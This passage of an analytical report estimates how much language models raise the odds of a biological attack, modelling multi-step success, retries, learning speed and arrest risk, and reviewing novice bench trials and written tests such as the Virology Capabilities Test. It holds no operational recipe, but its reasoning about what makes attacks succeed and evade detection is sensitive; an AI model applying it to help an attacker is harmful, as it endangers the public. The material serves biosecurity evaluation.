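| Average chance at each step, without a model | 50% | 50% |
| Average chance at the four steps, with a model | 90% | 90% |
| Overall success rate, without a model | 0.8% | 23.9% |
| Overall success rate, with a model | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Relative uplift | 10.5 | About 1 |

An experiment that tested every participant on every step separately would get the same averages from both populations, even though the model multiplies overall success by ten in the first and makes almost no difference in the second. In the second population, skilled people gain nothing because they already succeeded 90% of the time at each step. Unskilled people go from one success in ten million attempts to one in about 1,500, but they still usually fail at the three steps where the model doesn't help.

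An analyst therefore needs to know whether the people who fail at one step also fail at the others. Separate figures for each type of actor help because they distinguish experts from novices, but ability also varies within each group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different user groups and levels of expertise.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) shows how much small differences in success at each stage of an attack can grow when multiplied together. Walsh used scores from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks, each corresponding roughly to one stage. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. He treated the accuracy scores as chances of success, multiplied them across the five tasks in 10,000 simulated attempts, and assumed that a success would kill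 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths was 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, or 3.4 times as many.

Raising the chance of success at each of the five stages by about 28% makes overall success 3.4 times as likely. But the OpenAI researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so much of that increase could be chance variation compounded five times. Scoring five out of ten on a written answer also doesn't mean having a 50% chance of carrying out the task, as Walsh acknowledges when he distinguishes between developing a plan and executing it. And because he drew each task's score from its own distribution, his simulation ignores any tendency for the same people to do well on all five. The exercise usefully demonstrates the method, but the 3.4 figure is not a measurement of uplift.

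### Repeated tries and faster learning

A chain of single chances also leaves out that people can usually try again after a failure. If each try independently has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n tries works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures below are invented, and in each row the model doubles p.

| Chance per try, without and with a model | Chance of success in ten tries, without a model | With a model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
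|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 1.96 | 4.7 points |
| 5% and 10% | 40% | 65% | 1.6 | 25 points |
| 30% and 60% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 1.03 | 2.8 points |

The relative gain is largest for the least skilled people. A person with a 0.5% chance at each try will probably fail all ten times, so doubling his chance nearly doubles his overall chance of success. A person with a 30% chance would almost certainly have succeeded eventually, so the model mainly saves him time. The absolute gain is largest in the middle row, for people who are skilled enough to benefit but not to succeed reliably without help.

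If help doubles participants' chance of success in an experiment that gives them one try, an analyst should treat doubling as the upper limit for several tries. For skilled people, the increase over several tries may be very small. Real attempts differ in how many tries they allow, because materials, money and patience run out. If only one try is possible, the total uplift equals the uplift per try.

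Help with finding out why a try failed could make the next try more likely to succeed, or it could shorten the time between tries and so allow more of them. If each try has a 5% chance of success, going from ten tries to 20 raises the overall chance from 40% to 64%, almost the same gain as doubling the chance per try. Doubling both the number of tries and the chance per try raises it to 88%.

People also learn from their failures. Suppose a person starts with a 1% chance of success and gains one percentage point after each failed try. His chance of succeeding within ten tries is 43%. If a model helps him learn twice as fast, gaining two points after each failure, that chance rises to 66%. The model makes no difference on the first try, so an experiment with a single try would show no uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends that evaluators measure troubleshooting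 and recovery from failure separately from planning and physical work.

Walsh likewise counts needing fewer rounds of trial and error as a form of uplift, because each round takes time, money and materials. In 2024 he found too little published data to make a general estimate of the reduction. Developers usually compare an AI method and a conventional one over the same number of rounds, which doesn't show how many more rounds the conventional method would have needed to catch up. One specialised tool he discusses gave results nearly 29 times better than a conventional method on one task, but did no better on a second, very similar one. Its developers had also spent more than 12 months building it, which counts against any time it saves.

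Speed matters most if people give up early. Righetti expects only 32% of those who put in a month of effort to last three months, 16% to last six and 8% to last a year. The median respondent in his survey of experts put a science graduate's chance of succeeding in the laboratory at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Together, these figures give an overall success rate of about 1%, with more than half of it coming from the 8% who last a year.

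If a model let people achieve in three months what would otherwise take six, and in six what would otherwise take twelve, the overall rate would rise by almost three-quarters, to 1.7%. (This assumes that success does not rise beyond 7% after the first year.) The rate would rise even if no one learned anything they couldn't have learned by persisting. Righetti concludes that AI would have a large effect only if it sped up novices substantially within the first three to six months, which he considers a comparatively high bar.

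### Time and the risk of discovery

Faster work can also reduce the risk of discovery, which no instructions address directly. If the police have a 3% chance of discovering a project each month, it has a 48% chance of remaining undiscovered for 24 months and a 69% chance for 12. Finishing in 12 months instead of 24 therefore raises the success rate by a factor of 1.44, even if the work itself is no more likely to succeed.

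The ceiling formula leaves this gain out because it holds N constant. In the example where I is 20% and N is 5%, perfect information raises the success rate from 1% to 5%. If it also halves the time the project takes, N rises to 7.2%, and the uplift is 7.2-fold instead of fivefold. Analysts should still count arrest among the causes of failure that information does not relieve, but they should hold the monthly risk of arrest constant and let the total risk depend on how long the project lasts.

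The gain from finishing sooner depends on how closely the authorities are watching. A study of terrorists in the United States, cited by Righetti, found that 80% of lone actors went more than a year between first preparations and arrest, compared with 50% of groups. If the risk were constant, this would mean a monthly chance of arrest of about 1.8% for lone actors and 5.6% for groups. Finishing in one year instead of two would then raise a lone actor's chance of avoiding arrest from 64% to 80%, and a group's from 25% to 50%. Groups would gain more because they face a greater risk each month. Righetti treats the figures as upper limits on how well people avoid detection, since it is unclear how much illegal activity they engaged in before their arrest.

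The assumption of a constant monthly risk may be wrong. If discovery depends on how many purchases or tries a person makes, making the same number in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged, while making fewer tries would lower it. Using a language model could also add a risk, because the company that runs it might notice the user and alert the authorities. If this raised the monthly chance of discovery from 3% to 6.5%, the chance of remaining undiscovered for 12 months would be 45%, slightly lower than the 48% for someone who works for 24 months without the model.

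### When advice lowers the odds

Wrong advice can make uplift negative. Suppose that a model's advice multiplies the chance of passing a step by 1.2 when it is right and makes the step fail when it is wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, the average multiplier is 1.08, and over four such steps the chance of passing all four rises by 36%. If one answer in five is wrong, the average multiplier is 0.96, and the chance of passing all four falls by 15%. Users are worse off than they would be without the advice once more than about 17% of the answers are wrong.

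How many errors users can tolerate depends on how much the correct answers help. If correct advice raises the chance of success at a step from 50% to 90%, the model remains useful on average until about 44% of its answers are wrong. So an error rate alone doesn't show whether a model helps. That also depends on the errors people would have made without it, since they can find bad advice on the internet too.

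Errors do less harm when people notice them. Suppose that someone can make ten tries, each with a 5% chance of success, and bad advice wastes two of them. His overall chance falls from 40% to 34%. To make up for the loss, the model would have to raise his chance in each of the remaining eight tries to about 6.2%. An error that nobody notices can spoil all the work that depends on it, and Ouagrham-Gormley warns that novices may overlook critical errors. Novices, who have the most to gain from good advice, are also the least able to reject bad advice.

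Direct evidence of negative uplift in weapons-related work is scarce. Anterola and colleagues mention that in Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 was judged slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made more critical errors. But the trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues caution that the difference may be noise. A model that is less helpful than its predecessor may also be better than no model.

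### Help with starting and persisting

A model can increase the number of successes without improving anyone's skill, by persuading more people to start or to continue. Suppose that 100 people start, 20 of them persist to the later steps, and 5% of those 20 succeed. A model then encourages another 20 to persist, but they are less able and only 2% of them succeed. The expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.4, a relative uplift of 1.4 for the people who started.

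Yet among those who reach the later steps, the success rate falls from 5% to 3.5%. An analyst who looked only at this group would conclude that the model had made people worse at the work, even though nobody's chance of success had fallen and more people had succeeded. The comparison should cover everyone who started, including those who gave up.

An experiment that pays participants to stay until the end can underestimate a model's effect. Everyone then persists with or without the model, so the experiment can't detect any effect on persistence. On Righetti's figures, a model that doubled the share of people who last three months, six months and a year would double the overall success rate, even if it taught them nothing.

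## Laboratory trials with novices

A ceiling on uplift shows how much perfect information could add. Existing models give imperfect information to people who may misunderstand it, and only experiments can show how much that helps. The most direct experiment is a bench trial, in which people do physical laboratory work with or without a model. Few researchers have run one with novices, because it takes a laboratory, months of preparation and many volunteers. In the largest such trial, novices with a model did no better overall than novices with only the internet. Some commentators concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge stops people, and others that the models of 2025 were not good enough. The trial is weaker evidence for either conclusion than its main result suggests.

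### How the largest trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial and admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. But about four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they weren't typical members of the public.

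The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone attempted five tasks, all harmless stand-ins for skills that laboratory virologists use. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three. Participants received goals but no instructions. They worked alone, could try each task as often as they liked, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 39 four-hour sessions totaled 156 hours, about four ordinary working weeks.

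The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the model group faced one fewer obstacle than most real users would. The trial added newer models as the companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived only in August, when most of the trial was over.

The researchers also tried to keep the control group from using AI by blocking chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Only four of the 76 people later admitted to occasional use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Participants in both groups could read online forums but not post, and they had no email or messaging, so they could not ask people they knew for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

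### Nine people finished

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The single-task percentages below come from Active Site's summary of the trial, and the last two columns are calculated from the numbers of people those percentages imply.

| Skill tested | With models | Internet only | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 1.05 |
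| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% | 14 points | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −3 points | 0.85 |
| Getting cells to make a harmless product (core) | 18% | 12% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| Measuring a sample | 10% | 7% | 4 points | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive, came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the control group succeeded at it, a statistically significant difference. This result calls for caution mainly because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one could easily look significant by chance. Leaving out people who quit can also mislead, since a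 model may affect who quits, but this is less of a concern here because the groups lost almost the same number (13 and 12).

The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. The average includes people who never succeeded, so the gap is partly due to more people succeeding in the model group. Speed matters if most people give up within months, as Righetti assumes. But the researchers found no significant difference in speed on any other task or on the core sequence as a whole.

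Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. (Active Site's summary, which counts fewer steps, has it ahead at 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because a person who gets far into a task adds to the group's score at every step along the way, so a few able people can raise many of the figures at once. A statistical model that allows for this put the probability that language models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

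After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that a language model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there was a 95% probability that the true figure lay in that range, given the data and the assumptions of their statistical model. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. This estimate deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can pick one that happens to show an effect. However, three other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled results.

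The researchers estimate a gain of 1.32 for the whole sequence of three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It would be a mistake to compound the gain of 1.4 over the three tasks, which would give nearly 2.9 (the cube of the unrounded figure, 1.42).

More participants completed all three tasks than the success rates for each task would predict, partly because those who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. Active Site describes the chance of completing the sequence as the product of the chances for the three tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 2.0% with models and 1.2% without, but 5.2% and 6.6% finished. Some of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try the third core task. Allowing for that raises the expected rates only to 2.8% and 2.2%. With only nine successes, luck could account for some of the rest,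 but the pattern is what one would expect if a few able people did well at everything. Those people may have needed a model least, in which case a model could improve average performance on single tasks without adding many people who complete them all.

### What the null result rules out

The published P value for the core sequence is 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, the model group would still have had at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that models are useless. With five successes in the control group, the model group would have needed 13, or 17% of its members, for a significant result. A model that nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 12%, would usually have produced fewer than 13 successes.

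Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which in this trial is almost the same as doubling the success rate. It would have missed such an effect nearly two times in three. Its power to detect an odds ratio of 3 was 73%. The researchers had planned for 90% power, but they had expected far more people to finish. At the success rate they found, even 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would take about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

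The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, a statistically insignificant difference with a standard error of about 3.8 points. A normal approximation gives a 95% range of about −9 to +6 points. That approximation is poor with only nine successes, but a method designed for small numbers gives nearly the same range, −10 to +7. Both ranges exclude a large absolute gain under the trial's conditions, such as the ten points that Righetti assumed for science graduates.

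The trial provides much less information about relative uplift. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. (The upper limit matches that of the pooled estimate by coincidence.) When few people succeed without a model, even a large multiple adds only a few percentage points. The uncertainty about the ratio makes risk harder to estimate, because the ratio carries over to real attempts better than the percentage-point difference does.

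Given nine successes in all, a split of four to five is about 2.4 times as likely if models have no effect as if they double the odds of success, and about six times as likely as if they triple them. Someone who had considered no effect and a doubling equally probable should now favour no effect by about 70% to 30%, so a doubling remains plausible.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. The researchers had assumed higher rates when planning the trial, about 19% and 40%.

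The forecast of 12% for the internet group could be right, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. For the model group the range is about 2% to 13%, so the forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would finish with a model's help when they predicted 27%. The 15-point gain they expected is also outside the trial's range. But their forecasts imply that a model multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is just inside the range of 0.24 to 2.62.

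Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. High scores on written tests may have raised this group's expectations, because models were already outscoring specialists on some of them. According to METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Righetti worked on the trial, several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results. A modest reduction seems right, though anyone whose estimate relied on a large absolute gain for novices should lower it more.

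### Smaller bench studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran with ten of the laboratory's employees. The participants had about three days to get common laboratory bacteria to make a harmless protein, and those who failed could try once more. None of them had done this kind of work before. Five used only the internet, and the other five used both the internet and o1, a ChatGPT model.

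| | With ChatGPT | Internet only | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the work on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Chemical test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, ChatGPT users had three of the four successes, three times as many as the internet group. If ChatGPT made no difference, they would still get at least three about 26% of the time by chance. Their advantage shrank when people could try again, as expected if repetition lets unassisted people catch up. Ten people are far too few to establish either the advantage or its decline. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the internet group's results overstate what novices could do alone.

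Given the small numbers, the scientists argue that bench studies should give up on statistical significance, since people and circumstances vary too much, and should instead record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong. Their observations include problems that success rates would miss. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Such details can explain a result, but measuring the size of the uplift still requires counting successes. An analyst who wants to multiply a success rate can do little with one based on ten people.

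The British government's AI Security Institute has also studied novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, along with the Los Alamos pilot and work by Anthropic. They describe such hands-on studies as rare, and as either short or limited to ten people or fewer. Studies this short or small could reveal a very large effect or help researchers design a better trial, but they are weak evidence about a project that takes months.

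### Why the models did not help more

Four explanations for the null result have some support: the novices lacked manual skill, the models gave bad advice, the novices asked poor questions, and the novices did not try hard enough. An analyst needs to know how much each one mattered, because better models would fix only some of these problems.

The DNA task provides the best evidence on the first two. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose which components to combine and how, and a model could in principle have made that whole choice for them. The trial's original records seemed to show that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. On those figures, about four in five of the people with the right materials failed at the bench, which looks like a lack of manual skill.

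Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, compared participants' conversations with the models against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people recorded as requesting the correct materials had asked for several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used an unsuitable combination and another four used an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

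The recount cuts the number of failures that could be due to practical work from 44 to 17, but those 17 were still more than half of the 29 people with a workable plan. The 41% success rate may overstate novices' manual skill, since people who worked out a correct plan were probably more careful or able than the rest. It also covers only people with models. The control group had to make the same choice without one, and 18% of its members completed the task.

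These figures give a rough upper limit on how much better advice about this one decision could have helped. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 (48%) ended up with a workable plan, and 12 succeeded. Perfect advice would have given all 60 a workable plan. If the other 31 had then done as well at the bench as those 29, the number who succeeded would have slightly more than doubled, to about 25. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the control group. If completion of the core sequence had also doubled, about 11% of the model group would have finished it, a relative uplift of around 1.6 but still far below the 27% that forecasters expected. Bad advice on this decision can therefore explain why the models failed to beat the internet, but not why so few people finished.

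The transcripts settle part of the argument about tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Because most of the novices hadn't received good advice on this task, the trial cannot show that good advice is useless to people without manual skill. SecureBio had taken a public position on the question before it released the reanalysis. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which it published a week earlier, warns biosecurity specialists against relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience to keep people from causing harm. But SecureBio's recount rests on notebooks that others could check, and the trial's own researchers had also reported that models frequently gave wrong answers on this task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group did, but they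 were no quicker to submit a correct one.

Wrong answers did the most harm because novices could not recognise them, which is the problem Ouagrham-Gormley warns about. In the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with models seem to have learned this gradually. Between the second week and the eighth, they came to think that the models helped them less, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

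Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that novices need demonstrations. Watching someone do a procedure can convey things that are hard to put in writing. But inexperience was a bigger obstacle in some tasks than in others. Among people with only the internet, 55% managed cell culture, which was expected to be difficult without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey could cite this as evidence that novices can acquire such skills from words and videos. Ouagrham-Gormley could reply that one basic skill is far from enough for a working programme, and that far fewer people succeeded at the later tasks.

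Poor questions probably mattered too, though the evidence is mixed. Everyone had four hours of general training in using language models before the trial, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though they could have used a model to get feedback on photographs of their experiments. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. However, heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. This comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use. The range of uncertainty also includes a considerable benefit.

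Low motivation is a less well supported explanation. The participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, which is a poor substitute for the determination of someone like Breivik. But they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. More determined people would probably have done better in both groups. They might also have gained more from a model, by checking its answers and persisting after it misled them, or less, by finding their own way without it. We cannot tell which from this trial.

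The evidence suggests that both bad advice and limited manual skill held the novices back, with bad advice mattering more on the DNA task. Lack of manual practice should therefore stay in the lowest grade of the earlier table, for causes that information can hardly relieve, but with less confidence. The faster progress in cell culture hints that advice can replace some practice.

### From a supplied laboratory to a real attempt

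Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, so the control group's 6.6% success rate doesn't show how often real attempts would succeed. They also simplified some tasks and set each one separately, so no participant had to complete a whole project. They warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project without further expertise or resources. The success rate also depends on what counts as success. For one core task, the researchers lowered the required yield after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, because participants had received too little material to reach the original target.

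If, hypothetically, only one novice in ten could obtain premises and materials, the trial's rates would fall to 0.66% without a model and 0.52% with one. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the absolute difference would shrink to a tenth of its size. An analyst should therefore take the ratio from a bench trial and the base rate from elsewhere, and should widen the range for the ratio because the participants differ from real actors.

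Some features of the trial made the work harder than it might be in reality. Participants had eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas a person working alone could take a year, read in the evenings and write to a specialist under some pretext. More time would probably raise the success rate with or without a model. It might shrink the model's relative uplift, as extra attempts did at Los Alamos, or increase it if people learned to use the models better. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

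Five people succeeded with only the internet for help, which is a reason to doubt claims that untrained people can never do this kind of work. Righetti told the Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. The trial also gave analysts their first large measurement of what novices can do in a laboratory, a question on which specialists had disagreed widely. However, completing three separate, simplified tasks in a supplied laboratory is much easier than making a weapon, and the finding applies only to harmless materials. No public experiment has shown whether AI helps people make dangerous viruses or bacteria, and an attempt to find out would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention.

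A null result for novices is also weak evidence about people with more training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests in the same article that someone with an advanced degree in biology might gain more from a model. Experts have less room to improve, but they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, which would have prevented some of the failures in the DNA task. Torres says the field lacks good data on whether models most help trained scientists or people who are especially skilled at using AI. METR calls for pilot trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

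### Trials with newer models

No bench trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public as of early November 2026. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site planned a follow-up for later in the year. Rodriguez and colleagues still think future trials could find larger uplift from newer models.

They have some grounds for expecting it. In their tests, 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that had misled participants, and Torres also says that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers. The calculation above suggests that up to twice as many people with models might complete the DNA task if advice on it became reliable. But correct answers on screen do not guarantee success in the lab. The 2025 forecasters had also seen models do well on screen, and they expected a gain that did not appear. Using the 2025 trial as an estimate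 for current models would be the opposite mistake, because more capable models have since replaced the ones it tested.

Trial results will probably always lag behind the models. Setting up the first trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, which is between the estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million spent on two major written biology tests. It considers the shortage of people who can organise such trials a bigger obstacle than money. Much of the cost is fixed, so testing an additional model in the same trial is comparatively cheap.

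METR therefore proposes a bench trial about every six months. Between trials, developers would use written tests, which they would check against each new trial. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't do that, so trial results six months later would come too late. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because those take months to develop too.

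## Written tests and the developers' own assessments

Bench trials are slow and expensive, so developers judge their models mainly by written tests, in which a person or a model answers questions or drafts a plan but does no laboratory work. Novices using the models of mid-2025 did much better on such tests than novices with only the internet, although models of the same generation made no clear difference in bench trials. Several developers have added safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model would help someone build a weapon. This is a weaker claim than having measured such help, and a risk estimate should treat the two differently.

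### What written tests leave out

A written test can measure how well someone recalls facts, plans a project or explains why an experiment failed. It does not measure manual practice, equipment, materials, secrecy or the determination to continue after months without success. In the formula for the ceiling on uplift, it provides evidence about part of I, the chance of getting past the obstacles that information can reduce, but not about N, the chance of getting past the rest.

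Even diagnosing failed work is easier in a written test, because whoever wrote the question has already noticed the relevant details and described them accurately.

*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the aim of SecureBio, which writes such tests, as moving beyond whether a model knows biology to whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Testing a model alone addresses only the first question, while comparing people with and without a model comes closer to addressing the second, even if they do all the work on a computer.

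### Novices with and without models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, compared how 57 novices did on eight sets of biology tasks with and without language models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten of the novices, mostly with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between working with models and without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one longer task, either with models or without. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. The available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

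Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is only a 3.4-fold increase. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the paper labels the interval as one. For a group that starts at 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with a model, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the starting accuracy, which is a substantial gain even at the lower end.

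The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, whose author drafted it with a chatbot's help, objects that the multiplier is less impressive given the rates behind it. Novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. The low starting rate made a large multiple possible, but the models still had to produce the 12-point gain. The objection is stronger against applying the same multiple to more capable people, who have less room to improve.

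The figure is also approximate for other reasons. The same ten people produced all the results on the six shorter tests, so those results depend heavily on how those ten happened to use the models. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which a typical novice lacks.

Novices with models did better than the internet group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology planning task, they scored 53% and the internet group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models added little because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of a model's value on such a task comes from finding the right source. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 15 people did the task, some models refused to help with parts of it, and the researchers accidentally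 left a required section out of the instructions.

In its summary of the study, Scale AI accepts that people would still have to translate this knowledge into real-world action, but the paper suggests that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. The experiment cannot establish that, because it was done entirely on computers and nobody had to perform a procedure.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

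The best-known of the eight tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and, according to SecureBio, excludes overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a situation and lists four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

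This marking rule keeps scores low and magnifies differences between groups. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole question right 4.7% of the time. Raising his accuracy on single statements by a third, to 80%, raises that figure more than fivefold, to 26%.

The novices' scores differed by about as much, at 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and people with models did better on that too. The finding that people scored higher with models therefore holds under both measures, but the size of the multiple depends a good deal on the marking. All-or-nothing marking may still be reasonable in a subject where one wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

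The novices' scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the scores for the experts and o3 come from the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Claude Opus 4.5's score comes from *Biological weapons development*, TakeOverBench's compilation of published scores. The three newest results come from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

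| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with only the internet | 22.1% |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| o3 alone (April 2025) | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone (November 2025) | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone (June 2026) | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone (September 2026) | 55.8% |

The test conditions favoured the assisted novices over the experts. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices could take up to an hour and a half and answered a selection of only 60 questions. On a related test of general molecular biology methods, experts outscored novices with models, 33% to 25%.

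Virologists averaged 22% on the test's questions in their own specialties, yet they presumably get experiments to work. In a laboratory they can repeat a failed step and ask colleagues, and the test allowed neither. A model's score of 56% therefore doesn't mean that someone using it would be more than twice as capable as a virologist at laboratory work.

Novices with models also did much worse than the models did alone, and would have scored higher on the VCT by copying o3's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' output, and that about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. Even when participants with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. On one general test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models outscored the best model, but some participants had found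 its questions online.

Because of this gap between models and their users, a developer that tests only the model will overstate what a novice can currently get from it. But novices could gain more from the same model by trusting it more, without any technical progress. Trusting a model that is usually better than they are raises novices' scores on a written test, but in a laboratory it could lead them to spend weeks following a confident, wrong answer, as some participants in the bench trial did.

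Scores on the VCT have risen by about 12 points since o3, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert who took it. Hindustan Times puts the latest models on a par with teams of leading virologists. However, these results are not all independent evidence, because SecureBio wrote the test, helped run the study with novices and evaluates models for OpenAI before their release. Several developers also use the test, so if it is a poor guide to practical ability, all of these assessments share that flaw.

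### Planning studies that newer models overtook

Earlier studies asked people to write a plan for an attack rather than answer separate questions. Sceptics still cite the first two, which found little or no benefit from language models, but both tested models that are now several generations old.

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared plans by people with different levels of experience, some of whom used a language model as well as the internet. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the result reflects both the models' lack of ability and their safeguards. By December 2025, two RAND scientists were reporting that commercially available models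 could help with a particularly difficult stage of work with a virus.

The OpenAI experiment whose scores Walsh used in his simulation was published in January 2024. It avoided this problem by using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests. Access to the model raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten, compared with 0.25 for students. The gains were not statistically significant, but the difference between them is a first hint that people with more training might get more from a model. If models mainly supplied missing facts, one would expect students to gain more. In July 2025, OpenAI stopped relying on reassuring results of this kind and began to treat a new model as potentially able to help novices.

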